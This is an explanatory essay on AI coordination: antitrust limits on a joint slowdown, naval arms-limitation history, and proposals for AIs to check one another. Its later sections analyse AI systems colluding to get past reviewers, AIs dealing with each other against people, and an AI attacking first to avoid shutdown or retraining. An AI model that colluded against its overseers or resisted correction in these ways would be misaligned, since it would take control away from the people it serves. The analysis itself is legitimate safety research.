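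The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's postponement of one training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and considers it slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so researchers can keep improving methods and use them in the next model when training begins.

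A waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research would have a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland forecasts that a 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found a similar effect on the arrival of superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm the forecast. They explain that during the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

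These forecasts estimate how long a delay would postpone new capabilities but don't cover how much safer it would make them. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next model arrived almost on schedule. But Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures comes close to adding that much time.

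Lifland doubts that American companies could gain enough time by slowing down together, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore favours pausing AI research at once while trying to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is. If most of it could be solved in a year or two, American companies might be able to slow down for long enough without losing their lead.

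### When joint restraint looks like a cartel

An agreement among AI developers to slow down has the same form as a cartel. Competitors agree to compete less, and the agreement lasts only while none of them would gain by cheating. Customers lose something in both cases. But a safety agreement may protect people outside the market from a disaster, while price-fixing benefits only the sellers. Developers could also profit from a slowdown, however, by spending less on research or by setting rules that keep new competitors out.

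American antitrust law has no simple way to weigh harm to customers against other people's safety. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering the reasons for them, and judge others under the "rule of reason", by their effect on competition. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it depended on the premise that competition itself was unreasonable.

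In his September essay, Amodei called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

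On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of other paying customers. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent. Asking for permission may therefore increase a company's legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described concern within AI companies that working together might attract antitrust scrutiny.

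The subscribers object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. Their objection would not apply to Anthropic's November delay, but in the race models a slowdown by one company achieves the least.

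Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

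Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies may not be allowed to weigh competition against safety. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

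The antitrust risk of an agreement between AI companies depends largely on what they agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour need not slow anyone down, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a proposal for regulators to confirm that they would judge such research under the rule of reason. A joint pause is harder to defend because its purpose is to reduce competition. Legislation would avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. It would also bind companies that had refused to agree.

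An agreement would still need a way to detect cheating. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner". The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could do some of that verification if they didn't depend on the companies they inspect.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have limited an expensive race before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large fleets of battleships, and by 1921 the navy took nearly a third of Japan's national budget. In February 1922 the three countries, together with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of their largest warships:

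| Country | Limit in tons |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the countries agreed to build none for ten years. They also scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, from which their larger navies could have threatened it.

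The treaty had no inspectors, but it required the countries to tell one another the size of each new ship and the dates they began and finished building it. They also had to make scrapped ships useless for combat by a deadline. Rivals could check much of this themselves, since a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch. By contrast, a company can train an AI model in an ordinary-looking data centre, and outsiders who count the chips there still can't see what the company is using them for.

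Competition moved to the ships the treaty limited less strictly. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not cap the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of them, many at the limit. Italy and Japan also built some that exceeded it, and a few thousand extra tons were harder to detect than an extra battleship. Similarly, a limit on one stage of AI training leaves companies free to put more effort into the others. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the number of cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan, and extended the halt in battleship building to 1936.

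The limits lasted only as long as all three leading navies preferred them to a race. Many Japanese officers resented their navy's smaller allowance, and by the mid-1930s Japan was demanding equality, which the United States and Britain refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required for withdrawal, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and took great care to hide its size.

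## Proposals to let many powerful AIs balance each other

The naval treaties tried to keep rivals from growing too strong. Another way to stop one rival from dominating is to let them all grow strong and rely on each to resist the others. James Madison used this reasoning to defend the American constitution in 1788, when he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Presidents, legislators and judges would each want to protect their own powers, and the constitution gave them ways to do it, such as the president's veto. Some AI researchers hope that many powerful AI systems could check one another in the same way.

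Madison called the government's dependence on the people the "primary control" and treated the balance between its branches as an extra precaution. AI systems aren't elected, so a balance between them protects people only if people have some other way to control them.

### The case for balance

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has argued that good AI systems will counter bad ones, much as the police counter criminals. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he also warned that an AI that acts without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. In 2023, when he worked at Meta, he defended open models, saying that they encourage competition and let a wider variety of people develop AI, according to The Decoder. Critics replied that those people would include criminals and terrorists.

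Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the 2018 award, also wants aligned AI systems to help protect people from dangerous ones. But in a statement to the US Senate, he called for strong democratic and multilateral control of the protective systems, because people can easily make a safe AI unsafe or redirect it to harmful ends. A protective AI could become dangerous if someone stole and retrained it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano stated the hope for balance more precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof that in games such as noughts and crosses, the second player has no strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, since an extra mark never hurts, and both players would win, which is impossible.

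Christiano assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, a similar-sized group of people with aligned AIs could do about as well. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the AI makes a fortune in cloud computing, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the profits to its owners. People could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the unaligned AI, and by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. People would then keep about 99% of the total. They wouldn't have to decide in advance how to use their influence, because money, computers and allies are useful for almost any purpose.

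Christiano regards this as a reasonable default, not a proven result, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to align their AIs, and without aligned AIs they can't copy the strategy. Some strategies are also impossible to copy. If a group with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, the other 99% can't usefully make the same threat. An AI that doesn't need food or air can threaten to release a plague, but people, who need both, can't threaten it in the same way.

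The arithmetic also assumes that influence grows roughly in proportion to resources. If a hidden group with 1% of the resources can destroy everyone else in a surprise attack, its starting share is a poor predictor of its final share.

### Many specialists instead of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people could get reliable work out of AI systems they don't trust individually. One system might design a vaccine factory while several others are rewarded for finding flaws in the design. The designer could get a dangerous design approved only if all of the reviewers kept quiet.

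Drexler suggests several ways to make collusion difficult. Developers can use many systems, train them differently and give them opposed objectives. They can restrict which systems exchange messages. They can start every task with a fresh copy that has no memory of the last one, so that no system can reward another for earlier help.

Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of reporting a flaw that it would gain by hiding. If ten reviewers decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 11%. Ten copies of the same model may all make the same decision, which would keep that chance near 80%, the same as for a single reviewer.

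Adding systems can make a successful plot more likely if the plot needs only some of them. Suppose each system has an independent 20% chance of being willing to join, and three are enough to succeed. The chance that at least three are willing is 0.8% with three systems and 32% with ten. Dictators keep their inner circles small for much the same reason. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on arrangements in which a single refusal exposes or stops the plot.

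Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of AIs colluding under a different arrangement doesn't refute him. He also thinks the safe arrangements are practical, since engineers already like to use independent reviewers and fixed models. But customers often want agents that remember past work and talk freely to other agents, and each of these features removes an obstacle to collusion.

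### Would the AIs make a deal without people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, expects Drexler's arrangements to fail once the systems are much smarter than the people who design them. He argues that if twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, people should expect them to find a way, even if nobody can say in advance what it will be.

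The systems could make a deal without sharing any goals. One that wants paperclips and another that wants staples would both prefer half of the world's metal to a fight that might leave them with none. Opposed payoffs, like those in AI debate, would remove this reason to deal only if the systems cared about nothing but those payoffs. Yudkowsky also thinks that very capable AIs could predict one another well enough to trust a deal, but that people couldn't join it because they couldn't predict the AIs. He adds that if people did understand an AI that well, they could bargain with it directly and wouldn't need the other AIs.

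This argument gives the AIs a reason to avoid fighting each other, but it doesn't show who will ally with whom. Suppose that people and two AIs, A and B, share 100 units of resources, and that any two of the three can defeat the third in a war that destroys 10 units. If A and B attack the people, they get 45 each. The people can offer A 50 to side with them against B, and keep 40. B can then make A a better offer, and the bidding may never end. Any of the three could lose, but the people are as likely as either AI to end up on the winning side.

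Now suppose the people add nothing to A's strength. If A sides with them, it has only an even chance of beating B and collecting its 50 units, so their offer is worth 25. A does better to take the 45 from its deal with B. Besides rivalry between the AIs, people therefore need something that helps an ally win, and the ally has to believe they will keep their side of the bargain.

### Legal rights as a reason for peace

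Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to make a bargain between people and AIs easier by changing the law. AI systems are now their owners' property, so an owner can lawfully shut down or retrain any system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to act sooner. Salib and Goldstein represent the problem with these payoffs:

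| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People don't attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. They don't rely on a treaty between humans and AIs, because the winner of a war could ignore or destroy the courts. With these rights, an AI could trade a vaccine design for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

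The total counts later trades as much as the present one. If they count for less, then by the same reasoning as for the two petrol stations, peace is better for both sides only if each values the next trade at 99.94% or more of the present one. With one trade a day, each side must value a gain a year from now at about 80% or more of the same gain today. With one trade a week, the figure is about 97%, so frequent trade makes peace much easier to sustain.

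Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Both sides have to expect restraint. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights could help with this too, because it would show that people intended to trade.

How much each side gets from peace depends on its strength and on how much a war would destroy. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

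If the AI would win 95% of the time, it could expect 76% of the resources from the same war, and people could expect 4%. Both sides would still do better with a deal that left people with anything between 4% and 24%. But if the war destroyed only 1% of resources, that range would shrink to about 5–6%. An AI that was certain to win at no cost would not need to offer people anything. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails against an AI that strong.

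They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, partly because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than anyone else in the hospital still hires a typist, because typing would take time away from surgery. An AI might similarly pay people to maintain its servers. The argument fails if the AI and its human workers need the same scarce resource, such as energy, and keeping people alive uses more of it than their work is worth.

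Property could also help an AI prepare for war. Salib and Goldstein would let an AI keep its rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. They add that, at worst, rights postpone a conflict that would otherwise happen at once. That claim follows from their assumption that both sides attack under present law. If an AI would have stayed peaceful anyway, making it richer might only add to the danger. Their model also treats all AIs as one player, so it can't show whether several of them would trade with people or join forces against them.

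### Burning the cosmic commons

AIs that never attack anyone could still ruin what they share by competing for it. The standard extreme example, from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), is competition to settle other stars. Hanson wrote the paper mainly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but its argument applies to any expanding population, including AIs.

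In Hanson's model, a colony grows at one star and then launches many small ships, called seeds, towards other stars. The first seed to reach a star keeps it, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star.

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources to build one seed and doubles them every ten years. Each flight covers 50 light years in 100 years, and one seed in a thousand survives. After about 100 years of growth, the colony can launch a thousand seeds and expect one to arrive. A new generation starts every 200 years, so the frontier moves at a quarter of the speed of light.

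If some colonists spend half their resources on living well, they need another ten years to double what remains, so they reach the next star ten years after the others and fall ten years further behind with each generation. After a hundred generations they are a thousand years late, and somebody else has taken the stars they were heading for.

Colonists who save more don't keep the extra for long either. If a colony could launch enough seeds for two to survive, it could instead launch half as many ten years earlier, and its descendants would pull ahead. At the front, an average of only one seed from each colony therefore survives to found another, because competition has made colonies use everything else they produced to spread faster.

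This outcome can happen even if nobody prefers it. Those who hold back fall behind the front, so the front comes to consist of the descendants of those who didn't. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because those at the front have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit.

### Property rights among the stars

Enforceable property rights over the empty stars would remove the reason to hurry, because a colony could use its resources as it liked and still claim its share later. Hanson thought such rights would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, and left them and other kinds of coordination for later research. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during "a crucial era". That era probably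 has to come before the first launch, because a ship that left early would be hard to catch.

Selection also takes many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists go through many because they make short trips. With flights of 50 light years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes 2,000 generations. Ships that travel directly to distant galaxies have few generations in which a preference for speed could spread, and they need only limited resources at the start. They could still race, but only if their makers chose to.

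### Harm without a culprit

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies automate their management and then their production, and increasingly trade with one another. They become a "production web" that can run without people. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

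Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues much as before when other agents take over the same roles. Closing one automated company doesn't stop the web if another can fill its orders. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the idea, explains that a market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies or effective regulation, can account for an outcome better than the conduct of particular firms. If so, someone who checks each AI separately could miss the danger, just as someone who inspects each boat separately can miss overfishing.

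Christiano replies by applying strategy-stealing to this story. A company with an aligned AI can automate as fully as its competitors and trade in the same web. Its shareholders should then get the profits and be able to spend them on what they want, including survival.

But shareholders can control their own company and still lose from what all the companies do together. Suppose there are 100 companies, each with different owners. Each company can earn 10 for its owners by polluting water, but the pollution does 30 in damage, spread evenly across all 100 groups of owners. One company's pollution costs its own owners 0.3, so polluting leaves them 9.7 better off. When all 100 companies pollute, each group earns 10 and loses 30. An AI that faithfully served one group would advise it to pollute and to support a law against pollution.

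Such a law would solve the problem if people could still pass and enforce it. In Critch's story, by the time people recognise the danger, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The best reply to him is therefore that people should agree on limits while they still control the machines, and that AIs that are good at negotiating could help them reach agreement.

### Values that win by wasting

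A law or treaty works best when everybody would rather stop. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two civilisations racing to settle the stars. Both may want to go slower, and a reliable agreement would then help both. The problem is harder if some agents, which Carlsmith calls locusts, want growth and consumption for their own sake.

A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips wouldn't do that willingly, because it would lose material for paperclips. It would have the same reason to agree to a slower race as an AI that wanted to fill the universe with happy people. The locust loses nothing it values by burning the galaxy, so it would gain little from a treaty. Strategy-stealing also fails, because copying the locust would destroy what the other side wanted to save.

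Other values may also be a handicap. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying. An agent that stops to check whether it is causing suffering may lose to one that doesn't, even if the winner would regret the result on reflection.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least with locusts. Somebody would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or keep the locusts from becoming strong. He finds this frightening, because an authority able to do it could become a tyranny or halt progress. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts that build spaceships and fight wars must be intelligent, and nobody knows whether such intelligence comes with consciousness.

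A commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. Locusts would then be unable to seize what others had settled, and the commenter estimates that leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. However, easier defence helps whoever reaches a star first, including locusts. Peaceful agents may therefore still have to hurry to settle empty stars, or agree on borders with everyone else and defend them together against the locusts.

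### The nearest test: cyber attack and defence

People already use AI both to break into computer systems and to protect them, so cybersecurity is the closest current test of whether good AI can counter bad AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models cybersecurity as a contest like the lottery contests in the laboratory. An attacker and a defender each choose how much AI to use, and their choices determine the chance of a break-in.

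The model is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose the chance of a break-in without AI is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

1. The attacker uses AI to make attacks twice as effective. The odds rise to 1 to 2, a chance of 33%.
2. The defender responds with AI that makes the defences three times as effective. The odds fall to 1 to 6, a chance of 14%.
3. The attacker's AI learns to evade the new defences, which are now only twice as effective as the old ones. The odds return to 1 to 4, and the chance to 20%.

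Both sides have now paid for AI, and the risk is the same as it was at the start. Bono calls the loss in the third step the "adversarial discount". The more a defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it.

Bono compares the two sides with a ratio, *R*, which is how much one more unit of attacking AI raises the chance of a break-in, divided by how much one more unit of defensive AI lowers it. Adding a unit to each side makes a break-in less likely when *R* is below 1 and more likely when *R* is above 1, where the attacker has the advantage.

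An organisation usually has many attack surfaces, such as its email, its website and its employees' laptops. Let *N* be their number. At the start of the race, if defenders have to divide their attention evenly among them,

*R* = *αN*/(*δ*(1 + *γ*(*N* − 1))).

Here *α* measures how much AI initially helps the attacker, and *δ* measures how much it would help a defender with only one surface to protect. The term *γ* measures how much a warning on one surface helps detect attacks on the others. It ranges from 0, where the warning is no help on other surfaces, to 1, where it is equally useful on all of them.

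Suppose *α* is 1 and *δ* is 4, so that AI favours the defender of a single surface. The ratio then depends on how well warnings carry over:

| Attack surfaces | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.2 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

With ten surfaces and no shared warnings, the attacker has the advantage even though AI is better at defence. A *γ* of only 0.2 reverses this, but it isn't quite enough with 100 surfaces.

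The ratio isn't enough to predict who will win. It counts units of AI in use, not dollars, so a defender with a ratio of 0.5 may still struggle if defensive AI costs three times as much. The ratio also rises as the defender adds more AI, because the attacker then has more to gain from evasion.

Bono also argues that organisations spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing warnings. A bank that strengthens its own defences may merely send attackers to another bank. A shared warning helps every bank, but the bank that provides it gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono extends the model to this case by argument and doesn't solve a version with several defenders.

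Defenders can also use AI to attack their own systems and repair the flaws it finds. Bono expects this to shrink the adversarial discount but not remove it. Attackers can adapt to a new defence at once, while defenders have to fix each flaw without breaking anything or interrupting a service.

Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that millions of websites run on, and its maintainers release a fix. LeCun hopes for this outcome because the defenders found the flaw first and one fix can protect every site that installs it.

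But each site's operator still has to install the fix, and an attacker needs only one site that is late to do so. If the flaw leaks before the fix is ready, attackers with AI may exploit it first. Operators can take their sites offline in the meantime, but then visitors can't use them.

The defenders in this example also have advantages they might lack in a contest between powerful AIs. The maintainers can issue a fix, site owners can disconnect their sites, and the AI systems have no control over either decision. Even a good record in cybersecurity would therefore be much weaker evidence about AIs with aims of their own than about AI as a tool.

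### What each position has to assume

The proposals and objections differ in what they assume about strength, the cost of conflict and the place of people:

| Position | Relative strength | Cost of conflict | Place of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI counters bad AI | Defenders can match attackers | Low enough that society survives the attacks that succeed | They control the good AIs |
| Specialised AIs check each other (Drexler) | No system can bypass the others | One refusal can stop a plot before it does harm | They design the system and act on its warnings |
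| Strategy-stealing (Christiano) | People and aligned AIs hold most resources | No small group can destroy everything or profit by threatening to | They own what their AIs gain |
| AIs make a deal without people (Yudkowsky) | AIs together far outmatch people | High between AIs, low against people | They have nothing the AIs need, or no way to make a credible promise |
| Legal rights for AIs (Salib and Goldstein) | AIs are strong but could lose | High for both sides | They trade with AIs and enforce contracts |
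| Competition does the damage (Hanson, Critch, Carlsmith) | Fast or ruthless agents outgrow the rest | Damage builds up even without a war | They lose control, or their values cost too much to keep |

Relative strength can also change quickly. If two AIs are evenly matched today, and one becomes 10% more capable each month while the other becomes 5% more capable, the first is 75% ahead after a year. The second can catch up by copying it, but only if it finds out what the first is doing and still has time to respond.
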